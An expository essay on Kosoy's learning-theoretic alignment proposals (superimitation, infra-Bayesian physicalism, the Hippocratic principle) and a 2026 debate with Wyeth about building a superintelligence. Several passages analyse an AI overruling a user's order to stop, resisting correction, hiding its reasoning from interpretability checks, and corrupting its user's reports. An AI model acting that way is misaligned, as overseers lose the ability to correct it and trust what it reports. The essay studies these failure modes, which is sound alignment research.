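The AI that starts from her beliefs follows the test result. The other AI treats the infection even if the test points to the genetic illness, because it still considers an infection 11 times as likely. It may be right, but the programmer has no reason to think so. If she had a reason, such as records of thousands of similar patients, her expectations would already take it into account, and an AI that started from her beliefs could use the records too.

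More evidence would usually settle the disagreement. After five independent tests that all pointed to the genetic illness, even the AI that began 99 per cent sure of an infection would put the probability of infection at only about 0.2 per cent. But some choices have to be made before enough evidence is available. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake a "trap", and Kosoy gives a simple case with two possible environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one. In the other, the results are reversed. If the agent has to choose before it can tell the environments apart, no policy does well in both.

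A stronger reason for using the user's beliefs is that no theorem can guarantee good results in every environment that contains traps. Any guarantee has to be relative to somebody's starting beliefs, and the user would choose her own. The AI can therefore meet the criterion and still do great harm. If the user is so certain a supplement is harmless that she wouldn't think it worth testing, an AI with her beliefs won't test it either.

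### The two halves of the criterion

Axiological alignment is Kosoy's term for the part of the criterion that concerns the utility function, and it is more or less the same as outer alignment. An AI that wrongly concludes that the programmer enjoys booking late fails this part, however accurate its other beliefs are. Epistemic alignment is the part that concerns beliefs. An AI with exactly the programmer's values fails this part if it believes in a simulation that she would have no reason to believe in.

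Kosoy argues that epistemic alignment implies inner alignment. In learning theory, a system's hypotheses are the models it might learn, and a mesa-optimizer would be one of them. If the AI starts with the user's beliefs, it will accept a malign model only if she would accept it given the same evidence. This argument covers optimizers inside hypotheses, but a proof would also have to exclude optimizers that arise in the process that searches for hypotheses or plans. Kosoy hopes to do this with a guarantee for the whole algorithm.

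#### Getting the values right

The axiological half of superimitation depends on Kosoy's agency measure, ADAM. Her uniqueness conjecture would have been a first step towards proving that the measure identifies the right goal, but the conjecture is false in its original form.

The criterion may not require uniqueness, though. It would be enough if the best policy for any high-scoring utility function came within ε of the best policy for the user's own. The two functions from the counterexample with the green lights, 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), never differ by more than 1/6, and the second is never lower than the first. An AI that acts on the wrong one therefore never loses more than 1/6 of the scale, whatever gambles it faces, though that is still a large error.

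The earlier counterexample is worse. Its substitute function assigns zero utility to everything that follows an action the user never takes. If the AI had a much better way to use that action, it could miss most of what she values. A useful theorem would have to exclude such functions or show that they don't score highly for the kind of agent a person is.

#### Getting the beliefs right

The epistemic half depends on the unproved conjecture that two physicalist agents in close contact will come to agree, and on the AI's prior being close enough to the user's. Kosoy presumes the two priors would differ about as much as simplicity priors based on different universal computers. If translating programs from one computer to the other takes 20 bits, the two priors' weights for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of about a million. Evidence can overcome a difference that large, unless the AI falls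 into a trap first.

The doubt about whether people are physicalist agents affects the search for the user's values as well as the conjecture.

### What kind of agent is the user?

An agency measure for cartesian agents covers goals about the agent's actions and observations, whereas one for physicalist agents covers goals about which programs the universe runs and what they output. Suppose the programmer phones her mother every Sunday. With ADAM in its present form, the AI might infer that she wants to hear her mother sounding well, a goal that a good recording could satisfy. With a physicalist measure, it could infer that she wants her mother to be well.

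In 2023 Kosoy saw three possible designs:

| Design | The user is | The AI is | Main difficulty in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared physicalism | Physicalist | Physicalist | The theory forbade some human preferences |
| Transcartesian AI | Cartesian | Built around the user's point of view | Only a rough sketch existed |
| Translated values | Cartesian | Physicalist | The AI would ignore some of what the user dislikes |

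Shared physicalism fits best with the agreement conjecture, because the conjecture is about physicalist agents. Kosoy and Appel give a reason to doubt that people are physicalist agents. Human ancestors had no need to be physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special.

Proofs about this design also need a new starting point. The uniqueness conjecture began with AIXI, but there is no obvious physicalist equivalent, because an uncomputable agent has no source code it could use to find itself in the universe. Kosoy and Appel define a physicalist measure of intelligence and expect that agents can have arbitrarily high finite scores, but leave the proof for later. A theorem about values would have to describe what happens as the score rises, without relying on an ideal agent as the limit.

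A transcartesian AI would give another agent, in this case the user, the special place that a cartesian agent reserves for itself. The AI's hypotheses would describe the world from the programmer's point of view. Kosoy thought she could formalise this with mathematics similar to the physicalist theory's.

This would bring the AI's beliefs closer to the programmer's in form, but it might also give the AI her weaknesses. A cartesian agent gives too much weight to simulators who target its own point of view. If the programmer is cartesian, the hypotheses that simulators could exploit are those in which they target her, and an AI that met Criterion A would give those hypotheses as much weight as her prior does. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether her beliefs should be defined by her prior or by her considered opinion of that prior.

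With translated values, the AI would infer a cartesian utility function and convert it into a physicalist one. Kosoy and Appel give a method for converting the values of an agent that cares only about its own experiences. The method finds the histories that the agent actually experiences, assigns each one the loss of its worst possible continuation, and uses the lowest of these losses. If the universe runs copies of the programmer, and she assigns a loss of 2 to one copy's life and 9 to the life of every other copy, the converted loss is 2, however many copies have the worse life.

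### A preference the 2021 theory forbade

This neglect of the worse-off copy follows from the monotonicity principle. In the 2021 theory, an agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. Because the agent also plans for the worst case its beliefs allow, it evaluates every situation as if any further programs that would make the situation worse were also running. Kosoy and Appel prove that adjusting the agent's loss function in this way leaves its expected losses unchanged.

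Suppose there are only two programs, one in which a person is content and one in which a person is in agony. The programmer would rather the universe ran neither of them than the agony alone. Her losses might be as follows:

| Programs running | Programmer's loss | Loss the AI acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Contentment only | 0 | 7 |
| Agony only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

Each number in the last column is the highest loss the programmer assigns to that situation or to any situation with more programs running. Stopping the agony leaves the AI's loss unchanged, at 10 if only the agony is running and at 7 if both programs are, so the AI has no reason to stop it.

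In 2021 Kosoy and Appel thought that the practical damage might be small. An AI that had learned a user's values would choose wrongly between destroying everything and a future worse than that, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. It could also wrongly create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to do this. One exception is an AI that has to compromise between users, which might build a separate world for each of them and disregard the atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

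Kosoy made a similar point about translated values in 2023, writing that the AI would have no strong incentive to run the programs the user dislikes. This protection is weak, because an AI might find it convenient to predict how people react to bad news by simulating them in distress, and under the monotonicity principle it would have no reason to look for a kinder method.

### The proposed solution

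The solution that Kosoy now calls seemingly satisfactory changes what counts as a hypothesis. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis is directly about pairs (y, α), where y gives the output of every program and α is the set of possibilities that the physical facts leave open. It has to meet two conditions:

- As in the 2021 theory, y must be in α.
- If the hypothesis permits a pair (y, α), it must also permit every pair that replaces y with another member of α.

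For example, suppose a program could output 1, 2 or 3, and the physical facts leave all three open. A hypothesis that permits 1 must then also permit 2 and 3. An agent can't be certain what a program outputs in a universe that never runs it.

The 2021 theory further required that any hypothesis permitting a set α also permit smaller sets that contained the true outputs, so the agent always had to allow for more programs running. The new definition drops this requirement, so an agent can now believe that only the contented person's program is running and assign that situation the programmer's own loss of 0. The adjusted losses in the last column of the table no longer apply.

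The conservative bridge transform derives such a hypothesis from a description of physics. It starts with the results of the 2021 transform and keeps only those in which α is as large as possible. It then adds whatever the second condition requires, along with weighted averages and smaller contributions.

Kosoy and Appel considered a version of this idea in 2021. They called it an easy way to escape the monotonicity principle and expected it to interfere with learning. The later version has better mathematical support. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis, can produce every valid hypothesis, and changes nothing when applied a second time. Mixtures of valid hypotheses are also valid. Ogren treats results of this kind as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

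#### What the solution costs

The objection from 2021 still has some force, because under the conservative transform, learning more can add possibilities that the agent had ruled out. Under the 2021 transform, new information could only narrow the possibilities. Ogren's example is a universe with a single physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. If a hypothesis leaves the output completely open, nothing physical depends on the output, so the conservative transform implies that the program doesn't run. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the program counts as running.

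The choice of transform might matter for superimitation. A hypothesis could describe the programmer's office down to the furniture but leave out everything that depends on her decisions. The 2021 transform would leave open whether her program runs, while the conservative transform would imply that it doesn't, so the AI would find no user and discard the hypothesis. The AI might then have to rely on hypotheses detailed enough to contain her, even though infra-Bayesian beliefs are appealing because they can leave so much out.

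The AI is also limited in what it can learn. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle reflected a truth about learning that the new theory doesn't change: an agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't. Under the new theory, the AI can share the programmer's wish that no mind be in agony. It can avoid running minds in agony and stop any it finds, but no theorem could guarantee that it would learn when none were left.

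An AI with this wish may also become reluctant to think. To predict exactly how a person would react to something terrible, it would have to run that person's program, and in this theory running the program makes the experience occur. The AI can often avoid this by using rough rules that narrow down the answer. Ogren notes that the reluctance could still interfere with learning, and suggests that the AI might have to disregard such harm on a single trusted computer. A proof that the AI met Criterion A would have to account for that exception to the user's values.

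#### What it changes for superimitation

Shared physicalism benefits most, because it may no longer need an explanation of why the monotonicity principle should apply to the values people would reach on reflection. Kosoy had written that the design would require such an explanation, and that every one she could imagine meant accepting something hard to believe. She later noted that the explanation seems unnecessary. Whether people are physicalist agents is still an open question.

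Translated values also become more promising, because the AI no longer has to ignore programs that the user wants to prevent. However, the designers must now choose how to count copies of a person. Under the old theory, only the best-off copy could count, but Ogren points out that the new one allows many other rules. For the two copies of the programmer with losses of 2 and 9, the AI could use the average, 5.5, or the worse loss, 9. Her behaviour may not reveal which rule she would want, since she has presumably never had a copy.

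Ogren's 2025 article still uses the theory's old name, but the new one, formal computational realism, suits the revised theory, in which a hypothesis is only about programs, and physical states are used only to construct it. When a reader of the 2021 article asked what the physical states were for, Kosoy had made a similar suggestion, that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without them, though not without the bridge transform.

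### What exists as of late 2026

With the monotonicity problem apparently solved, the main parts of a proof stand as follows:

| Component | Status | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency measure | Defined, tentatively | ADAM, with a few simple properties, and a physicalist measure of intelligence | A computable version, and a proof that high scores identify the right goal |
| Agent detector | Informal | An exact bridge transform | An exact rule that combines the transform with an agency measure |
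| User identification | Informal | The idea of a tight causal loop | Exact definitions of the loop and its thresholds |
| Agreement result | Conjectured | An informal statement | An exact statement and a proof |
| Feasible algorithm | Informal | Proved guarantees for much simpler learning problems | An algorithm that can handle realistic models of the world |
| Full guarantee | Informal | Criterion A and an outline of an argument | A theorem that combines all the other parts |

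None of the six is proved. The agent detector is further along than its label suggests, because one of its two ingredients has an exact definition and theorems about it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* improves that ingredient, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Gergely Szűcs, extends it to quantum physics. The extension matters because the 2021 theory describes the universe with probabilities over a set of physical states, and quantum mechanics doesn't.

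#### The missing learning theory

Ogren calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Researchers would first have to define regret for a physicalist agent, then prove that some agent keeps its regret low. Ogren considers such regret bounds critical to any proof that an agent is safe and aligned. They would show how much the AI loses while it is learning, which is part of what ε has to measure. They would also show whether the AI can learn the user's values from the available evidence in a practical amount of time.

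The usual definitions don't easily apply to physicalist agents, partly because these agents have no proper update rule. Traps are also a problem because they prevent any agent from reliably learning which physical universe it is in.

Kosoy has sketched a way around this, in which the agent mainly learns mathematics. Given enough computing power, it can learn what programs output by running them, as long as the side effects are negligible. It can then use the results to approximate the best plan according to its prior about the physical universe. If that prior is the user's, the best plan is what Criterion A requires.

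#### The missing algorithm

Approximating the best plan is NP-hard if the environment may contain traps, even when the agent has only a few hypotheses and each is a small decision process with no randomness. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Fast algorithms with guarantees exist for some small decision processes without traps, but their running time grows with the number of states.

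A realistic model of the world has far too many states for this. A hundred objects that can each be in ten states have 10^100 possible arrangements, although it may take only a page to describe the objects and how they interact. Kosoy wants what she calls a frugal compositional language, which would build rich models from simple parts while keeping it feasible to find a good policy. She finds it plausible that deep learning already exploits such structure. She gives research on that question lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might help others build more capable AI.

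Much of the work by Kosoy, Appel and their students since 2023 concerns this part of the problem:

- Kosoy's paper on linear bandits proves regret bounds for simple repeated choices where the learner's model leaves some questions open.
- The later paper with Appel as first author proves such bounds for a much broader class of decisions.
- Work on ambiguous online learning studies a learner that may give several answers at once. Its answer counts as correct if at least one of them is right and none is predictably wrong. Kosoy reached these results while looking for a frugal compositional language.
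- Ali Cataltepe, whom Kosoy supervised, worked on how to account for running time in string machines, a way of building computing devices from diagrams that might supply such a language.

*Stringological Sequence Prediction I*, posted in April 2026, is also about prediction. Stringology is the study of algorithms that work on sequences of symbols.

Hanna Gabor, another of Kosoy's students, developed infra-Bayesian haggling in 2024 as an approach to systems of several agents. It is more relevant to Kosoy's hope that AIs with different users will cooperate than to the six components. In her review of progress, Gabor mentions no new work on identifying the user.

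#### From an informal model to a working one

Kosoy expects the proposal to go through three stages. In 2023 she placed it at the first, an informal model that uses mathematical ideas but is not fully rigorous. The second is a toy model, in which researchers could prove alignment under unrealistic assumptions. They might begin by ignoring limits on computing power, then require an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the number of states, and later one whose running time grows moderately with the length of the description. The hundred objects have 10^100 states, but their description fits on a page.

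The last stage is a model realistic enough that people could build it at least in a utopian scenario, for instance if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years. The finished system might run code with a formally verified guarantee. Or it might follow the theory only loosely, and its designers would then have to argue convincingly that the differences don't matter.

The status of the components suggests that the proposal is still at the informal stage. This is partly because Kosoy wants the general theory of agents to be much more advanced before she gives superimitation more than second priority, and partly because few people work on it. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money to add a third researcher to her two-person group with Appel, but the appeal raised none. The group's main topics were compositional learning, metacognitive agents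 and systems of several agents, and she described superimitation as one candidate for the protocol that the theory might eventually be used to prove safe.

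## Deference to the user, and when such an AI should be built

If engineers launched one of these AIs with a mistake in its specification, they would want to stop it and fix the mistake. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it doesn't resist its designers' attempts to modify it or switch it off. Neither PreDCA nor superimitation guarantees corrigibility. In 2022 Kosoy listed "inherent incorrigibility" among PreDCA's weaknesses, because once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as the values it has inferred require.

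Suppose the AI is about to change the medicines that the programmer's mother takes, and the programmer tells it to stop. The programmer may have noticed an error in the AI's idea of what she wants, or she may be mistaken herself. Going ahead is worth 10 if the AI is right and −50 if the programmer is right, while stopping is worth 0. If the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the programmer is right, going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so it stops. If it thinks the chance is 1 per cent, going ahead is worth 9.4, so it overrules her.

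The AI would still stop if she cared enough about being obeyed. If overruling her lowers the value of the outcome by 20, by her own values, going ahead is worth 9.4 − 20 = −10.6. But the AI takes that reduction into account only if it has inferred her values correctly, which is what she doubts. She also can't replace its goal by changing her mind, because the AI serves the values she had before it first affected her. It treats her objection only as evidence about what those values were.

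### Which mistakes would correction fix?

Kosoy doesn't think the remedy is simply to add corrigibility, the willingness to accept modification. Designers want to be able to modify an AI mainly because the first version may be flawed, but she suggests that a flaw that can ruin the AI's alignment could also ruin its corrigibility.

Suppose the engineers add a rule that the AI must stop whenever its user tells it to. Whether this helps depends on the AI's flaw. The rule works if the AI has correctly identified the programmer as its user but wrongly thinks she enjoys booking late. If it has identified the fly on the screen as its user, the rule makes it obey the fly rather than the programmer.

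Kosoy concludes that corrigibility is well-posed only once someone specifies which parts of the design are free of flaws. People value it as a margin for error, so that a corrigible AI needs to be only approximately aligned. But this doesn't specify how large the margin is or which errors it covers. If it has to cover every possible error, she argues, corrigibility is the same as alignment. Corrigibility is also neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In theory, an AI could resist some modifications and always be right to do so, though she would regard resistance in practice as an enormous red flag. And a perfectly corrigible AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed correcting.

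In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the concept of corrigibility "not especially natural", which makes it hard to formalise and build. She is relatively pessimistic about approaches that rely on it.

One participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that people may still want corrigibility because they hope it consists of a few simple properties that engineers could get right before anyone knows what a fully aligned AI should do. Engineers could then build an AI slightly less capable than a person and study it while they worked out the rest. Kosoy doubted that this was the motive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which introduced the concept. As she understood MIRI's view, there wouldn't be time to study such an AI, and researchers would need a fairly good idea of what to do with a superhuman AI from the start.

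*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, apparently by Cole Wyeth, makes a stronger case for a margin. Engineers normally cope with the fragility of machine learning by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and patching it. This works because people are more capable than the system and can repair the damage. A superintelligent AI increasingly decides for itself how to recover from what people see as failures, and some of those failures may be unrecoverable.

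Kosoy is right that a margin for error has to cover particular errors, but that is a reason to specify them rather than drop the margin. The late bookings are an obvious candidate, because the proposal's own mathematics shows how the AI could make that error.

In 2022, Kosoy herself suggested using interpretability tools, which let people read what an AI is thinking. Before the AI did anything important, engineers could check which program it had identified as the user and what goal it had inferred. Wyeth doubts that this check would keep working, because a capable AI with the wrong goal benefits from being hard to read. If engineers notice the problem in time, they can go back to an earlier stage of training, but the AI might learn to hide its thinking in the next run too. The check seems more promising for a design with a separate, explicit step for identifying the user than for a network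 that learns everything together. Kosoy said that the idea needed more thought.

### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021, before PreDCA, Kosoy proposed a more modest requirement that she called the Hippocratic principle. An AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. This gives a user who would otherwise keep thinking about better designs a reason to switch the AI on, because the user would expect running it to be at least as good.

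In the formal version, the user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a single keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or hands control to her. The requirement is that, for every event T at which somebody might measure the outcome,

E over υ ∼ ζ of [ ( E[V_υ(T) | the user acts alone] − E[V_υ(T) | the AI is in charge] )₊ ] ≤ ε

Here υ is a possible universe, and ζ is the AI's prior over universes. V_υ(T) is how much the user values the state of that universe when T happens. T must be an event that is certain to happen eventually. The small plus sign means that a negative number counts as zero. The AI works out how much worse off the user would be in each universe than if she had acted alone, counts universes where she is better off as zero, and keeps the average below a small limit ε.

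The plus sign is what makes this a strict requirement. Suppose the AI could sell the programmer's flat to pay for research into her mother's illness:

| Hypothesis about the programmer | Weight | She acts alone | The AI sells the flat | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would gladly move | 0.9 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| She could never replace her home | 0.1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

On average, selling is worth 66 and not selling is worth 60, so an AI that maximised expected utility would sell. But the average shortfall from selling is 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the limit is 1, the principle forbids the sale until the AI has evidence that lowers the probability of the second hypothesis to about 3 per cent.

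The same rule makes the AI accept most corrections, because it can resist a modification only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless. It isn't enough for resisting to be good on average. Kosoy therefore considers the principle one precise form of corrigibility. The AI's information about what the user does and wants is the part of the design that has to be free of flaws. This information can be incomplete, but it must be reliable.

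#### Doing better than handing over control

An AI can meet the requirement by never acting. To show that a useful AI could meet it too, Kosoy sketched a method called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The programmer regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail at her task if she carries on alone, and when. The AI looks for a short series of actions that she might have taken herself and that will lead her to report better prospects. It then repeats this from the new position.

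The AI could improve the programmer's reports without improving her prospects, for instance by giving her a drug that makes her optimistic. Kosoy counts this as failing the task and limits the risk with quantilization. If the programmer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting her own reports in the next week, and the AI chooses at random from the best tenth of what she might do, the chance of corruption is at most 1 in 1,000.

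The steps have to be short because people mostly want help with things they would otherwise fail at. Over ten years, most futures in which the programmer reports success might be ones where something has corrupted her reports. Over one week, she hardly expects to fail, so an improved report is probably genuine.

A reader objected that this AI would pass only through situations that people recognise as good, whereas chess programs win partly by making moves that look bad to people. Kosoy replied that people can trust a move they don't understand if they know an exhaustive search produced it. She accepted that an AI using her method would play much better than its user but worse than an AI that tried only to win. Her AI might therefore be unable to compete with an unaligned one, though she thought it might be good enough.

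#### Adding it to PreDCA

Kosoy suggested in 2022 that PreDCA could be combined with the Hippocratic principle to avoid catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. PreDCA would make the AI try to do what its user wants, and the principle would help ensure that its actions turned out well. She didn't work out the details, but the natural way to combine them is to have the AI maximise the values it has inferred, subject to the limit on shortfalls.

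This would protect the programmer when the AI knows it might be mistaken, but much less when it is sure it isn't. If the AI gave a weight of only 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that she could never replace her home, the average shortfall would be 0.03, and the AI could sell the flat. Her regular reports would help by giving the AI evidence that doesn't depend on the agency measure. Kosoy still mentioned the principle in 2023 as a weak form of corrigibility that might be feasible, but the six steps of superimitation don't include it.

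The protection also depends on how well the user would do alone. If the programmer expected a hostile AI to destroy nearly everything next year, acting alone might be worth 5 instead of 60. Selling the flat would then involve no shortfall under either hypothesis, and the same would be true of many far more dangerous plans.

### Is a restricted AI easier to align?

Another way to limit the damage from a mistake is to build an AI that can do less. MIRI had considered using such an AI for a pivotal act, which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines as one large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The notorious example is melting all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. By Kosoy's account, MIRI's AI would be far better than people at a few things, such as designing microscopic robots, and somehow confined to those. The main reason to confine it was that a restricted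 AI would be easier to align.

Kosoy thinks, on the contrary, that a sovereign, meaning a full superintelligence that acts on its own judgement, is easier to align, by superimitation or something like it. She doesn't argue for this at length, but the design suggests a reason. An AI that has to find its user and infer their values needs a broad understanding of the world, so that understanding helps with alignment, whereas the designers of a restricted AI have to keep it out. One participant in the discussion wanted an AI that could reach every GPU in the open world but couldn't reason about decision theory, and it is hard to see how anyone would train one ability without the other.

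The claim depends on superimitation working, which nobody has proved. A sovereign could also be easier to align and still have a higher expected loss. Suppose a sovereign has a 10 per cent chance of having the wrong goal, in which case it would destroy everything, a loss of 100. A restricted AI has a 30 per cent chance of having the wrong goal, but its restrictions keep the loss to 10. The expected loss is then 10 for the sovereign and 3 for the restricted AI.

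### What the builder would promise

Critics of pivotal acts, including Christiano, say that planning one looks hostile to everybody else and could provoke others to strike first. Kosoy thinks this criticism is justified, and a commenter on her proposal called it a big mistake for MIRI to discuss such acts without saying that the people carrying them out should even try to obey the law. Kosoy considers a case where one AI is about to get far ahead of all others, and a group can align it but can't set up a trustworthy multinational project. She suggests that the group commit itself to the following:

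- It won't make anyone predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it.
- On Earth it will obey international law, and local law at least where the two are consistent. It may break a law only if that is absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war or worse.
- It will build utopian colonies in space and invite most people on Earth to move there.
- It may offer a place in the colonies to prisoners who face execution or treatment that breaks international rules, even if local law allows their captivity. Their own country may then exile them for good.
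- It will compensate economies that lose workers to the colonies or suffer other disruption.
- It won't intervene directly in international conflicts or upset the balance of power by supplying weapons, except where that is absolutely necessary to prevent massive violations of human rights and international law.
- It will use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it is persuading.

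Kosoy is by far the most confident in the first commitment, and thinks it would be more or less enough in an ideal world. A reader pointed out that it doesn't stop the winner from punishing people who failed to help. If two projects were competing, a bystander who didn't know which would win would have reason to fear both. Kosoy had never intended this, and agreed that the plan should explicitly rule out threats.

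Most of the risk comes from the exception for catastrophes. Kosoy's example is sabotaging a laboratory about to build an AI that would kill millions, when neither persuasion nor the authorities can stop it in time. The group and its AI would decide for themselves whether the danger was real. She mentions a more cautious version, which allows such action only if the catastrophe would also reach the colonies.

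A superimitator takes its goal from its user, so it would keep these promises only as far as she cared about keeping them when she switched it on. A promise she made insincerely, or valued a little less than something else, wouldn't bind it.

Another participant asked what evidence could show that a single AI will pull ahead, since acting on that belief could be very harmful if it were false. Kosoy called the present evidence "far from conclusive" in either direction. She said she would need to know only that the AI was aligned, not whether a single AI would pull ahead or even whether the AI would achieve its objectives.

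### The 2026 exchange

Wyeth's essay describes computational superimitation as resting on assumptions that "very few people understand well enough to question". Wyeth hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then try to build a superintelligence.

Kosoy answered for herself and for CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, adding that Appel might have his own view. CORAL is the group that she and Appel run. Kosoy's appeal for a third researcher put its spending over the previous year at about $400,000, from sources that included MIRI and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She said she does hope to build a superintelligence based on computational superimitation, or on something that develops from it, but only when four things are true:

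1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Researchers have extensively validated its assumptions in theory. They might do this by reducing the assumptions to a simple and intuitive core, studying in detail what follows from them, and connecting them to fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. Researchers have also validated the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and studying them with interpretability tools that come out of the theory.
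4. Waiting for stronger validation is infeasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She added that CORAL wants thoughtful criticism and will vocally support a global moratorium that would apply to CORAL too. Without one, CORAL doesn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

#### What the two sides have answered

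Wyeth doesn't identify a false assumption in superimitation. Kosoy's theory also at least partly addresses some of the essay's general objections to exact goals. Wyeth says people aren't perfectly rational, but the agency measure allows for imperfect agents. Wyeth also worries about a superintelligence whose hypotheses don't include the true world, a problem that infra-Bayesian beliefs are meant to handle.

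Superimitation also avoids part of what Wyeth considers the central difficulty. A machine may need to become competent before it can learn to care about somebody's preferences, and by then it can interfere with its own training. Kosoy's design includes the instruction to serve the user from the start, so the AI has to learn only who the user is and what she wants. This is an advantage if the instruction is right, but a wrong instruction would produce a competent AI that pursues the wrong goal and has no general reason to accept correction.

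In the discussion of *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a reader proposed pointing to a person in ordinary language, as developers do when they give a language model written principles. A description in words is much shorter than a formula. Another participant replied that further training for reward could make the model's use of those words drift from their normal meaning. Kosoy's approach avoids this drift but requires someone to find the formula.

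Her third condition partly answers the worry about having only one try, because engineers could make and correct mistakes on scaled-down models. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that experiments alone can't show how results will carry over to larger systems, but that experiments combined with a theory can be extremely powerful for this. Combining the two would make surprises less likely in the full system, though its designers still couldn't count on a second attempt.

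The complaint that few people can question the assumptions is still largely unanswered. CORAL can welcome criticism, but it needs critics who have learned the theory, and the conditions don't specify who would decide whether the validation was extensive enough. If the two people who developed the theory decide, they could easily share a blind spot. Reducing the assumptions to a simple core would help most, because outsiders could then examine them without mastering the rest of the mathematics.

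The two sides disagree about acting alone, and not only about its timing. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticises MIRI's earlier plan to have a small group build a superintelligence. It argues that most of the world wouldn't have trusted the group with that much power, and that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. The essay compares its argument to the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Kosoy's support for a moratorium and her list of promises address some of these concerns, but she rejects the requirement for scientific consensus if there is no moratorium, and she doesn't mention public support in her reply.

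Read literally, her conditions must all be met, so CORAL would have to finish the theory even if a rival were making progress. She doesn't say what CORAL would do if a rival were about to launch and the theory were only half finished. If she thought that the rival's AI had an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, that her own had a 50 per cent chance, and that launching first would stop the rival, launching would look better to her than waiting. Somebody who put the rival's risk at 20 per cent would want her to wait, but would have no say in the decision.
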